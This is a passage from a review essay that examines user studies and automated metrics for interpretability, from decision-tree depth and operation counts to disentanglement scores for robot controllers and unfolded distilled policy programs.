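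Not every study finds that names help. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) discusses experiments by Schmid and colleagues on logic programs. The results partly confirmed that programs are easier to understand if their structure makes them shorter. But participants did not answer consistently faster when all the terms had meaningful names, and encouraging them to think of names for the intermediate concepts didn't help either. A suitable name may therefore not be enough if the program is difficult for other reasons.

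These studies suggest that a new term is most likely to help if the reader already knows the concept or will use it often, the name fits the concept, and the explanation would be hard to follow without the term. It is most likely to hinder a reader who sees it only once, in a short explanation she could have followed anyway.

### Following rules and learning from them

In Lage and colleagues' experiments, the rules stayed on the screen, so participants could answer correctly by following them without understanding why they held. The rules were also arbitrary. There is no reason, for example, why a coughing alien would want grains at the weekend. Someone who checks a real medical model needs to judge whether its rules make sense, and Lage and colleagues say that future work has to connect their tasks to goals such as finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model. Cates and colleagues'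 naming task comes somewhat closer to testing understanding, since a programmer can calculate a function's output line by line without realising that it tests for a right angle.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people predicted a model's output both with and without an explanation in view. Those given rules did significantly better when they could see them, which suggests that rules are harder to recall than to read. A measure could therefore track how easily people follow a set of rules without tracking how much of it they remember.

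Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 experiments exactly, but *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested two ways of simplifying rules. Just under 100 people learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind of plant or fungus, they saw two examples with an explanation, then classified six new cases without one. One group received full explanations. For a second group, a program merged details that led to the same conclusion, so that "water" became "water or mud". A third group's explanations left out details that made no difference, and a fourth group's were simplified in both ways.

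People given explanations with merged details classified more cases correctly than people given full explanations (p = 0.009 for merging alone, p = 0.016 for merging and removal together). Merging alone did not make people significantly faster, but those given explanations with both changes were significantly faster than those given full explanations or merging alone. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that merging improves understanding while removal reduces effort. The evidence for removal is indirect, because they report no significant difference in speed between removal alone and full explanations. The groups were also small and uneven, with 15 to 44 people in each.

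The merged details had no names of their own, much like Lage and colleagues' spelled-out chunks. The study therefore shows that grouping can help without a new term, but not that naming the group would help further. Part of the benefit may also have come from extra information. A full explanation of a flower that grows in water mentions only water, whereas from "water or mud" the reader also learns how to classify a flower that grows in mud. A longer phrase can thus be more informative, even though it scores worse on a count of words or conditions.

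## Testing tree depth and operation counts on people

Some experiments compare decision trees with other kinds of model, and others compare trees with each other. Only comparisons between trees can test the assumption behind minimising depth, that people find shallower trees easier to read.

### Trees compared with tables, rules and graphs

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, tested several ways of presenting a model. According to the summary in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), business students with no experience of any of the formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. Huysmans and colleagues recorded accuracy, time and confidence. The best format was a single-hit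 decision table, in which every case matches exactly one rule.

An earlier experiment in Slovenia favoured trees. Vizjak Pavšič, Musek and Rajkovič (1995), in *Razumljivost baz znanja kot dejavnik učinkovitosti ekspertnih sistemov za podporo odločanju*, gave 266 school pupils and students multiple-choice questions about decisions such as buying a car or awarding a housing loan. Each participant saw the rules for these decisions as a tree, a table, a three-dimensional graph or a list of weights that showed how much each criterion mattered. The researchers scored each format as

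(correct answers − wrong answers) / (correct answers + wrong answers),

which is 1 if every answer is correct and 0 if half of them are. Trees scored 0.55, which means that 77.5% of answers were correct. Tables scored 0.32, graphs 0.26 and weights −0.07, although the weights also contained much less detail than the other formats.

The tables in this experiment used symbols for "any value" and "this value or better". These may have made the tables harder to read, which could help explain why the two studies disagree. Huysmans and colleagues' participants were also new to trees, which take some practice.

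Vizjak Pavšič and colleagues varied the size of the problem only slightly, using either two or three criteria. Trees were the only format that people didn't find substantially harder with three. The researchers attribute this to the reader being able to go straight from the first question to the right leaf without looking through the rest of the tree. If so, the difficulty of a single prediction should depend more on the length of that route than on the size of the whole tree.

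### Which trees are hardest to read

Piltaver and colleagues tested this with 11 trees that sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals and reptiles, by features such as feathers and number of legs. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, a depth of 2 to 7, and between two and four branches at each question. The 69 participants were data-mining researchers, computing students and other IT specialists, although 17 of them completed only the easiest task. Four tasks measured performance:

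| Task | What participants did | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Used the tree to find an animal's class | 97.6% |
| Explain | Said which features would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to belong to another class | 87.7% |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agreed with a statement about a class | 96.0% |
| Discover | Found the unusual feature of a minority within a class, such as birds that don't fly | 72.8% |

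The researchers distinguish the depth of the tree from what they call question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf that a participant needs to answer. Suppose the first question in a tree is whether the animal gives milk, and it takes six more to separate the reptiles from the fish. The tree's depth is 7, but someone classifying a cow needs only one question.

Question depth had the most influence of the properties they studied. In the classification task, they compared questions one step apart in question depth, on trees with the same number of leaves and branches. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and participants rated it significantly harder in 16. Accuracy didn't change, since hardly anyone made mistakes on this task. On the other tasks, accuracy tended to fall as question depth rose, but not significantly. The explanation task is weaker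 evidence about time, because participants had to click once for every question on the route, whereas classification always took a single click.

The numbers of leaves and branches also affected time and difficulty, but only for nontrivial questions. This makes sense if a reader who finds the answer near the top never looks at the rest of the tree.

Tree depth was harder to study because it depends on the number of leaves and branches. Piltaver and colleagues therefore asked participants to compare two trees, one of depth 2 and one of depth 4, that both had nine leaves and three branches at each question. The trees seemed equally comprehensible to 35% of participants, and only 29% saw more than a slight difference. About half of that 29% preferred the deeper tree. The researchers conclude that depth itself has no important influence. A single pair of small trees is weak evidence for such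 a general conclusion, but it shows that a tree can be twice as deep as another of the same size without most people finding it harder.

They also asked participants to rate all 11 trees, and correlated the average ratings with several measures of size. These are Pearson correlations, which show how closely two quantities follow a straight line:

| Measure | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
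| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Total number of questions and leaves | 0.88 |
| Tree depth | 0.57 |
| Number of branches at each question | 0.17 |

With only 11 trees, the figure for depth is very uncertain. If we treat the trees as a random sample, its approximate 95% interval is −0.05 to 0.87, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for the number of leaves. Depth also seems to have tracked the ratings mainly because trees with more leaves tend to be deeper. Among trees with the same number of leaves, depth had no consistent effect on the ratings.

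Piltaver and colleagues propose two more measures that account for the paths through a tree. The first adds up the depths of all the leaves, and its correlation with the ratings was 0.74. For the lopsided mail filter in the first section, this sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9, and for the balanced version it is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. The second adds up the number of branches at every question on the way to each leaf, and its correlation with the ratings was 0.90.

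Either sum can give more weight to leaves that more cases reach. If each leaf's weight is its share of the cases, the sum of depths becomes the average path length that Wu and colleagues penalised. The researchers report a weighted result only for the sum of branches, whose correlation rose to 0.94. In trees with two branches at every question, that weighted sum is twice the average path length, so both measures rank such trees in the same order. This is the best support so far for average path length as a guide to what people find difficult. But it is indirect, because some of the 11 trees had three or four branches at a question, and the ratings are opinions about whole trees rather than a test of whether anyone could use them.

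### Counting operations

Researchers can't use leaf count or depth to compare a tree with a neural network. A network has no leaves, and its depth is its number of layers, which isn't comparable with a tree's depth. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, wanted a proxy that would apply to any model, so they counted the operations a computer performs to produce one prediction, including arithmetic and yes-or-no checks. Before the experiment, they registered the hypotheses that people would take longer and make more mistakes as this number rose.

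The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is high enough. The network had three hidden units, each requiring a similar sum, and combined their outputs with further sums. The researchers presented these calculations as forms with blanks to fill in, and the tree as an ordinary diagram. All the models used artificial data, with inputs called a, b and so on.

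Participants first worked out the model's answer for one input, which tests simulatability. They then saw the same input with one value changed and had to give the model's new answer. For this "what if" question, they could see their earlier calculations but had no form for redoing them.

| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
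| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on each question and 25% on both. Participants did significantly better with trees than with the other models on every measure, but trees were still far from easy. If people either knew the answer or guessed, 77% correct means only about 54% knew it. Participants did no better than chance on the network's "what if" question.

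People took longer on both questions as the number of operations rose, most clearly on simulation, and some spent over half an hour simulating a network. Accuracy fell with more operations for trees but showed no clear trend for logistic regressions or networks, so the abstract's general statement that accuracy decreases with more operations is broader than the results support. Slack and colleagues judged these trends from graphs. All 15 statistical tests in the paper compare people's accuracy with guessing or with their accuracy on another kind of model.

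For trees, the count adds little to what Piltaver and colleagues measured. The program performs three operations for each question on the route, plus two at the leaf:

operations = 3 × questions on the route + 2

In Slack and colleagues' example, a route of five questions takes 17 operations and a route of ten takes 32. Ranking cases by operations therefore gives the same order as ranking them by route length. In both experiments, people took longer on longer routes.

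Operation counts would be more useful if they could compare different kinds of model, but the evidence that they can is weak. The counts for logistic regressions and networks didn't overlap, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more operations from the effect of a different kind of model. People were also not significantly worse at simulating the network than the logistic regression, although the network requires several sums instead of one. The measure also gives every operation the same weight. A person can see at a glance whether −80 is below 10, but will probably need a calculator to multiply −218 by −0.26. Running time, which researchers have used to score robot controllers, has the same weakness as a guide to human effort.

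Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. They say this needs more study, because the networks were the only models in their experiment that needed so many. By the formula above, a route through a tree would need about 33 questions to reach 100 operations, and many readers would presumably lose track long before that.

### Deeper trees with better ratings

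An experiment at Cardiff University seems to show the opposite. In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) told 57 psychology undergraduates that an AI system could predict almost perfectly which of two regions a wine came from, and asked them to try to do as well. Each wine had seven measurements, such as alcohol and colour intensity. Some participants had no help, while others saw a surrogate tree of depth 1, 2 or 3. Everyone classified 60 wines with feedback and 60 without. Participants with a tree then classified another 60 without it.

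People with a tree were much more accurate than people without one, but the tree's depth made almost no difference to accuracy. Decisions took about three times as long with a depth of 3 as with a depth of 1. Yet participants with deeper trees rated their understanding of the AI and their trust in it higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater depth makes the AI's behaviour more interpretable.

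This conclusion depends on what the ratings measure. The researchers averaged seven ratings, some of how well participants understood the AI and could predict it, and others of how accurate, complete and detailed the tree's explanation was. A tree with more questions is more detailed, so part of the score could rise even if nobody understood the AI any better. The accuracy figures are closer to a measure of simulatability, and they didn't improve with depth. They may have had little room to improve, since Zhang and colleagues say that participants put accuracy before speed and did about as well as the task allowed.

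Although the AI was the same in every group, participants who saw a tree of depth 1 or 2 generally trusted it less than those who saw no tree. The researchers suggest that an explanation can be too simple to inspire trust, which is plausible when the screen shows seven measurements and the tree uses only one. They also suggest that people who had worked hard with a deep tree may have persuaded themselves that the system deserved the effort. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people gave worse ratings to the rule sets that took them longer.

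Zhang and colleagues also report that the trees still improved performance after they were taken away. But accuracy fell significantly without the tree, and the comparison with the group that never had one isn't quite fair, because participants with a tree had already classified 120 wines by their last test, whereas the other group took its only test after 60.

### Fidelity and reading effort

A deeper surrogate tree can match the original model more often, because its extra questions let it separate cases that a shorter tree treats alike. But someone using the tree to predict the model also has more questions to work through and more chances to make a mistake.

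We can combine these effects if the model has only two possible answers. Let f be the tree's fidelity and r the probability that the reader follows the tree correctly. The reader predicts the model's answer if both the tree and the reader are right, or if the tree is wrong and the reader's mistake happens to cancel the error. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probability of a correct prediction is

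f × r + (1 − f) × (1 − r).

The following figures are invented, but they show what can happen:

| Depth | Fidelity | Tree followed correctly | Model predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 99% | 84.3% |
| 3 | 95% | 97% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% | 79.4% |

A tree becomes steadily harder to simulate as it gets deeper, but the reader's ability to predict the model from it rises and then falls. Depth would therefore appear to help in a study of depths 1 to 3 and to hurt in a study of depths 3 to 10. Zhang and colleagues suspect a similar pattern, although their trees covered too narrow a range to show it. They don't report the fidelity of each tree, so we can't tell whether the deeper trees described the AI much better than the shallow ones.

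Piltaver and colleagues and Slack and colleagues avoided this trade-off because their participants only had to work out what the displayed model would do, so f in the formula was always 1. Their results are about the effort of reading a tree, which is what a designer needs to know if the tree will make the decisions. A designer who uses a tree to explain a network also has to consider fidelity, because minimising depth can produce a tree that people follow perfectly but that gives them the wrong answer about the network. Even with tree regularization, Wu and colleagues' surrogates disagreed with their networks in up to 19% of cases.

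### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about depth comes from what researchers asked people to do. Participants who followed a single route were slower when the route was longer, but those who rated a whole tree paid more attention to the number of leaves. The number of leaves also mattered more when Piltaver and colleagues asked participants to find unusual animals, which required scanning most of the tree. Checking a negative statement took longer and caused more errors than checking a positive one. This effect, which could not be predicted from the model alone, was larger than that of question depth, leaves or branches.

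The results also depend on the range of tree sizes tested. Accuracy barely changed across Zhang and colleagues' three depths, or with question depth in Piltaver and colleagues' classification task, but it fell on longer routes in Slack and colleagues' experiment, where the trees had no depth limit. This is likely because extra questions slow people down from the start but cause mistakes only once the task becomes demanding. Similarly, across Piltaver and colleagues' tasks, accuracy began to fall only for questions that took more than about 10 seconds. If so, a study of small trees that measures only accuracy will miss the effect of depth.

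How a tree looks on the page can affect readers as much as its size. Piltaver and colleagues showed participants pairs of trees side by side and asked which was more comprehensible and by how much, from 0 (no difference) to 3 (much more). Participants on average preferred the version named first in each row of this table, except that they were divided about depth:

| Trees compared | Average preference |
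|---|---|
| Coloured diagram or plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves or 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names or meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Coloured diagram or simpler diagram | 1.1 |
| Ordered layout or random layout | 0.56 |
| Depth of 2 or depth of 4, with the same number of leaves | 0.15 |

The coloured diagram probably had an advantage because participants had used that style throughout the survey. Still, changing from a diagram to plain text bothered them more than adding six leaves, even though every measure of size is the same for both versions. Names may also help explain why people classified animals almost perfectly but answered only 77% of Slack and colleagues' tree questions correctly, since the inputs in those trees were called a and b. The experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

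Readers' experience affected some tasks far more than others. Data-mining experts answered 99% of classification questions correctly, and students made about three times as many mistakes, still a small number. When participants had to discover unusual animals, experts were right 89% of the time and students only 64%, but the two groups did not differ on the validation task. Piltaver and colleagues warn that studies using only students could therefore give biased results, a warning that applies to the Cardiff experiment and to Huysmans and colleagues' comparison of formats. Expertise in these studies means experience with trees. None of them tested people such as doctors on a tree about their own work, where knowledge of the subject might make a long route easy to follow or a short one look wrong.

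These differences make it unlikely that one measure of a tree will suit every purpose. An alternative is to let people choose the measure for each case. Slack and colleagues describe an earlier method by Lage and colleagues that includes user studies in training, so that people's performance helps determine which model the program selects. When Lage and colleagues applied it to decision trees, the measure it ended up optimising, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, varied between datasets.

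## Robot and game controllers scored without human readers

Researchers who train controllers for robots and video games have often used measures that need neither labelled concepts nor human readers. A controller, or policy, receives measurements or camera images and chooses an action many times a second. Many controllers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the network to earn more reward. Network Dissection would have no labels to compare the neurons with, because no dataset marks the moments when a robot is recovering from a slip the way Broden marks the pixels of a wheel.

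### Turning a neuron's output into rules

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) use decision trees to make up for the missing labels. They study small networks on three simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum up and keeping it upright (Pendulum), making a two-legged figure run (HalfCheetah), and keeping a car in its lane using camera images. In most of these networks, the layer they examine has only 4 to 10 neurons.

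They assume that a network is easier to interpret if each neuron captures one strategy, such as one phase of a stride. But nobody knows in advance which strategies a network has learned, so the program derives candidates from the network itself:

1. Run the controller and record each neuron's output along with the state of the world at that moment. For the pendulum, the state is its angle and angular velocity. For the car, it consists of six variables, such as speed and distance from the centre of the lane.
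2. For each neuron, fit a decision tree that predicts the neuron's output from the state. The tree may be at most three questions deep, and each leaf must contain at least 10% of the data.
3. Treat each route from the first question to a leaf as one strategy. In one pendulum network, for example, a route consists of the conditions "angular velocity above 0.44" and "angle at most −1.31".

These routes, or decision paths, replace the annotators' labels. Some correspond to events people can recognise. The researchers interpreted one branch in a HalfCheetah network as the start of a forward flip. One step after the running figure entered this branch, its average reward was 7.1, compared with 5.4 at other times. Three steps later it was 5.0, compared with 6.7. This fits a flip, which throws the body forward but leaves it in a bad position to keep running.

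The rules also helped the researchers predict which neurons mattered. In a car controller with eight neurons, they picked out three that seemed unimportant. Two responded mostly to speed, and the output of the third was so weakly related to the state that its tree contained no questions. After removing any one of these three, the car still completed at least 97% of its route without crashing, compared with at most 29% after removing any one of the other five. This is good evidence that the rules contain useful information about the controller, although the researchers who made the predictions had also designed the method.

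A car on a real road may not have exact measurements of its state, so Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to infer the decision path from a neuron's output. Depending on the network, on average only 24% to 47% of the conditions on the inferred path were true of the actual state for the pendulum, 48% to 59% for HalfCheetah, and 52% to 62% for driving. An explanation shown while the robot was moving could therefore describe a situation that the robot wasn't in. The three scores below use the recorded states, so these errors don't affect them.

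### Response variance, information gap and modularity

Response variance measures how much a neuron's output varies while the controller stays on one decision path. The program adjusts for the neuron's range, calculates this variance for every path, and averages the results. A low value means the neuron produces nearly the same output whenever its tree puts the state in the same leaf. Because the tree predicts a single value for each leaf, response variance also measures how badly the tree fits the neuron.

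The mutual information gap depends on whether one neuron stands out as the indicator of a path. Mutual information, measured in bits, is how much our uncertainty about whether the controller is on the path falls when we learn the neuron's output. Entropy is the total uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a path that the controller follows half the time. In simplified form,

gap = (information from the best neuron − information from the next-best neuron) / entropy of the path,

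averaged over all the paths. Suppose the entropy is 1 bit, the best neuron supplies 0.6 bits and the next-best supplies 0.2. The gap is then 0.4. If both neurons supplied 0.6 bits, the gap would be 0, because two neurons would be doing the same job.

The full formula includes a correction for paths that tend to occur together. A neuron that responds to "moving forward slowly" also carries some information about "moving forward fast", because the two are related. In the example, suppose the next-best neuron most closely matches another path, which shares 0.15 bits with the path we are scoring. The program then counts only 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 bits for the next-best neuron, and the gap rises to 0.55.

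Modularity takes the neuron's side of the same relationship, and is high if each neuron carries information about only one path. For each neuron, ignoring the correction, it is

1 − (sum of the squared information about all other paths) / (number of other paths × squared information about the best path).

If a neuron supplies 0.5 bits of information about its best path and 0.1 bits about each of two others, its modularity is 1 − 0.02/(2 × 0.25) = 0.96. Because the formula squares these values, small overlaps barely lower the score, which may be why every network's average was above 0.9.

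The gap and modularity measure how neatly a network divides its work among its neurons, but not how long the rules are or how many neurons a reader has to study. Wang and colleagues also applied the scores to a Decision Transformer, a much larger HalfCheetah controller, examining 128 of its neurons. It had better response variance and modularity than all the small networks, and its gap was slightly below their average. But the researchers say its much larger set of rules drastically increases the load on a reader.

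### Agreement with explanation size

Wang and colleagues checked the scores against three measures from Lage and colleagues' experiments on rules about aliens. "Vertical size" is the number of decision paths per neuron, "horizontal size" is the number of conditions in each path, and "cognitive chunks" are new symbols in the rules. They calculated all of these for six network designs. One is an ordinary fully connected network, and the other five (GRU, LSTM, ODE-RNN, CfC and NCP) carry information forward from one moment to the next. NCPs, or neural circuit policies, have far fewer connections than the rest. Two of the five researchers, Hasani and Rus, had helped develop NCPs.

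NCPs had the largest gap on all three tasks. They also had the shortest explanations on Pendulum and HalfCheetah, and the second shortest on driving. The table shows the reported rank correlations, with signs set so that a positive number means better scores go with shorter explanations.

| Task | Score | Paths per neuron | Conditions per path | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Variance | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
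| | Information gap | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| | Modularity | −0.11 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah | Variance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| | Information gap | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| | Modularity | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Driving | Variance | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| | Information gap | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | Modularity | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap consistently agrees best with explanation size. It did in eight of the nine comparisons. In the ninth, on HalfCheetah, variance agreed better with the number of paths.

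We can reproduce the highest correlation from the published driving results:

| Network | Information gap | Rank | Conditions per path | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.390 | 1 | 2.00 | 2 |
| LSTM | 0.195 | 2 | 2.06 | 3 |
| GRU | 0.161 | 3 | 1.94 | 1 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.159 | 4 | 2.24 | 4 |
| CfC | 0.139 | 5 | 2.43 | 6 |
| Fully connected | 0.135 | 6 | 2.36 | 5 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 1 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 8, so Spearman's correlation for the six networks is 1 − 6 × 8/(6 × 35) = 0.77. With six items, a correlation has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. If the two orderings were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as 0.77, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in ten. One of the six networks, the ODE-RNN, also failed to learn the task and completed only 42% of the route.

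The other two tasks are harder to judge. Applying the same formula to the six published averages gives correlations between the gap and the number of paths of 0.17 on Pendulum and 0.03 on HalfCheetah, well below the reported 0.43 and 0.42. The researchers trained each design five times on these tasks, so they probably correlated the 30 individual runs. The 0.886 threshold would not apply to 30 runs, but the five runs of each design are not independent evidence about designs.

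Much of the agreement on these two tasks comes from NCPs, which are far ahead on both measures. Without them, the correlation between the two measures' averages across the other five designs is −0.46 on Pendulum and −0.70 on HalfCheetah. The averages therefore provide no evidence that the gap can rank similar networks, which is what a designer would usually need it to do. The five designs differ by less than 0.4 paths per neuron, which is too little to show that a larger gap makes explanations longer.

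The differences in explanation size may also be too small to matter much. Participants in Lage and colleagues' study took about one second longer for each extra rule. At that rate, the largest difference on HalfCheetah, between 3.9 and 6.0 paths, would add about two seconds of reading time per neuron.

### Checking one proxy against another

Wang and colleagues infer from these results that networks whose neurons are more disentangled, meaning that each captures a separate strategy, "are more interpretable for humans". The first step in this inference is that the gap correlates with explanation size in robot controllers, and the second is that explanation size affected how quickly people answered questions about aliens. Even if both steps were sound, the conclusion would not follow, because one measure can correlate with a second, and the second with a third, without the first correlating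 with the third.

Suppose that, for the same set of networks, the gap had a correlation of 0.5 with short explanations, and short explanations had a correlation of 0.8 with how well people understood the networks. The correlation between the gap and understanding could then be anywhere in the range

0.5 × 0.8 ± √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.40 ± 0.52,

or from −0.12 to 0.92. It would have to be positive only if the squares of the two known correlations added up to more than 1, and here they add up to 0.89. The figure of 0.8 is also invented, since nobody has measured how well explanation size predicts people's understanding of these controllers.

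The two studies also define their measures differently. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, the horizontal size of a rule was the number of terms in its output, such as the foods an alien would accept. Wang and colleagues instead count the conditions that must hold before the rule applies. The rules in their appendix contain no invented terms such as "windy", and their chunk counts are consistent with counting the different state variables in each neuron's rules. If that is how they count chunks, "angle" is a chunk even though the reader has no definition to learn. The alien experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about either of Wang and colleagues' measures.

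The gap and explanation size are also calculated from the same trees, so some of the correlation between them may reflect this shared calculation rather than anything about the networks. In a robustness test on Pendulum, Wang and colleagues raised the minimum share of the data in each leaf from 1% to 20%, which restricts the trees to fewer paths. The gap increased for five of the six designs, although the networks stayed the same. The fully connected network's gap rose from 0.28 to 0.38, which put it ahead of the NCP. Simpler trees can thus produce both a larger gap and a smaller explanation.

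An explanation can also be short because it fails to explain the neuron. The car controller's neuron with no questions in its tree has the shortest explanation possible, because the state variables explain almost nothing about its output. Including such neurons in the average improves the network's score.

Checking a new measure against an established proxy is reasonable if the proxy has passed a test on people with similar material, and if the new measure is easier to calculate or works where the proxy doesn't. But explanation size is no harder to calculate than the gap once the trees exist, so a researcher who trusts explanation size can use that instead. The gap is worth adding only if it captures something that explanation size misses, such as whether a strategy depends on a single neuron. Whether this information helps a reader would need a separate test, because agreement with explanation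 size can't show that it does.

None of the scores is entirely free of human concepts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the state variables in advance, and that these variables may not be enough to describe what a controller has learned. The choice of variables affects the length of the trees. It also explains why the rules make sense to an engineer, who already knows what the angle of a thigh joint or the distance from the centre of a lane means.

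### Ten people guess the steering

In the appendix, Wang and colleagues report what they call a minimal experiment on ten people. Participants saw the view from the car's camera and the rules extracted from the controller's neurons, then chose which of two steering angles the controller would select. One was the controller's real choice and the other was a random angle in the opposite direction. Participants could also answer that they weren't sure, and they could tick a box if the rules didn't help. The questionnaire took about 20 minutes and had 62 questions about NCPs and 62 about the other designs.

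| Controller | Correct answers | Answers without a complaint that the rules didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| NCP | 64.8% | 97.1% |
| Other designs | 60.3% | 81.4% |

Because both accuracy figures are above 50%, the researchers conclude that the rules help people understand the controller's decisions. The experiment doesn't support this conclusion, since participants could also see the road. Someone who sees the road bend left can guess, without reading any rules, that the car will steer left. The paper describes no group that saw only the camera image, so we can't tell how much the rules contributed.

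The comparison between designs is more relevant to the scores. NCPs had the largest gap, and participants did better with them, which is encouraging. But the difference of 4.5 percentage points is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure, and the other five designs were combined into a single group. With only two groups, the experiment can't show whether ranking the six designs by gap would match ranking them by participants' accuracy. The researchers also note that the group with higher accuracy was more satisfied with the rules, but two groups are too few to establish a correlation. They say a more thorough study should follow.

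### Controllers rewritten as plain programs

Scores based on neurons can't be used to compare a neural network with a decision tree. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* by turning every controller into a short computer program. They then measure how long the program takes to choose an action and how many bytes of text it contains.

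They started with neural networks that other researchers had already trained and taught simpler models to imitate them, a process called distillation. The simpler models were 15 variants of linear models, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees with slanted boundaries, and small neural networks. The tasks included classic control problems, simulated robots, and Atari games.

The most obvious way to distil a controller is to record what the expert network does and train the student on those examples. This often fails, because the student's mistakes lead to situations that the expert never encountered. A method called DAgger corrects for this:

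1. Let the expert control the task, record its actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student control the task, and record what the expert would have done in each situation the student reaches.
3. Add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new student on all of them, and repeat.

On the control problems and robots, DAgger produced better students than simple copying. Kohler and colleagues obtained roughly 40,000 controllers in this way, about 35,000 of them for the control problems. Students almost always matched the expert on the control problems, but on the robots and Atari games they fell short on average, even with the best imitation method.

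The researchers used running time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and program size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. They chose these measures to reflect Lipton's distinction between following a single prediction and reading a whole model.

### Why the programs have to be unfolded

Running time depends on the software and hardware as well as the controller. Software for neural networks can process many numbers at once or use a graphics chip, while a set of logical rules may run one step at a time in a slower language. Comparing their running times would partly measure how well engineers had optimised the software. Kohler and colleagues criticise an earlier study of game controllers for this reason.

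A program's size is just as misleading if the program can call hidden code. For example, one of the controllers drives an underpowered car up a hill in a task called MountainCar. The original program represents this controller as a single command to predict an action from the state, and that command would look the same if it called a network with a million weights.

The researchers therefore "unfold" each controller by writing out all of its calculations in plain Python, to be carried out one after another. For MountainCar, the state consists of the car's position p and velocity v, and the unfolded program calculates a score for each of the three actions:

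- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

It then selects the action with the highest score. At a position of −0.5 and a velocity of 0.02, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right, the way it is already moving. At a velocity of −0.02, the scores are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. A reader can check both decisions with a calculator, which she couldn't do from the original one-line command.

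Unfolding also reveals some of the complexity that a tree's depth misses. A slanted question that combines ten measurements adds only 1 to the depth, but its unfolded version contains ten multiplications, which add to both the running time and the size. Similarly, when a tree uses a term such as "windy", the unfolded version includes the work of checking its definition. But the measures still start from a vocabulary that somebody chose. For the Atari games, Kohler and colleagues used a version that describes the objects in each game, such as the player and the enemies, instead of the pixels on the screen.

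Before unfolding, controllers of the same kind received almost identical scores, even if one had far more parameters than another. Kohler and colleagues reject these scores because they conflict with earlier findings that people judge trees of different sizes differently. After unfolding, no kind of controller had the best balance of reward and interpretability on every task. Small neural networks tended to earn the most reward on the control problems, while trees tended to do best on the Atari games. The researchers conclude that making a controller more interpretable doesn't always reduce its performance and can even improve it.

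This result is useful because it shows that a shorter or faster program can sometimes perform as well as a longer one. It is evidence about interpretability only if people find the shorter or faster programs easier to understand.

### The comparison with user studies

Kohler and colleagues write in their abstract that their method "leads to similar conclusions as user studies", but they tested no participants themselves. They mean that their measures rank the controllers in an order that fits what they take from earlier publications, mainly that people understand decision trees more easily than models built from equations. One of the works they cite for this belief has "a position paper" in its title. They also compare their results with Lipton's claim that a compact network can be easier to read as a whole than a very deep tree, which Lipton argued for but didn't test on readers.

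Even agreement with good user studies would be weak evidence for a measure if it concerned only the order of a few kinds of model. If studies had found trees the easiest of four kinds to read, a measure that ordered the four at random would also put trees first a quarter of the time. A measure could also put trees first without correctly ranking two trees by how easy they are to read, or a large tree against a small network.

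Kohler and colleagues reject the scores from before unfolding on the grounds that larger trees should be harder to read, so that expectation can't also count as independent support for the scores they kept. A better reason for unfolding is that differences in software and hardware give no information about readers.

At least for trees, Piltaver and colleagues' results on route length and number of leaves support Kohler and colleagues' measures more than Kohler and colleagues' own comparison does. A longer route increases the running time, and each extra leaf lengthens the unfolded program, so both measures probably put ordinary trees of very different sizes in roughly the right order.

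The case for running time is weaker when comparing different kinds of model because running time, like Slack and colleagues' operation counts, doesn't reflect how much harder arithmetic is for a person than a simple yes-or-no check.

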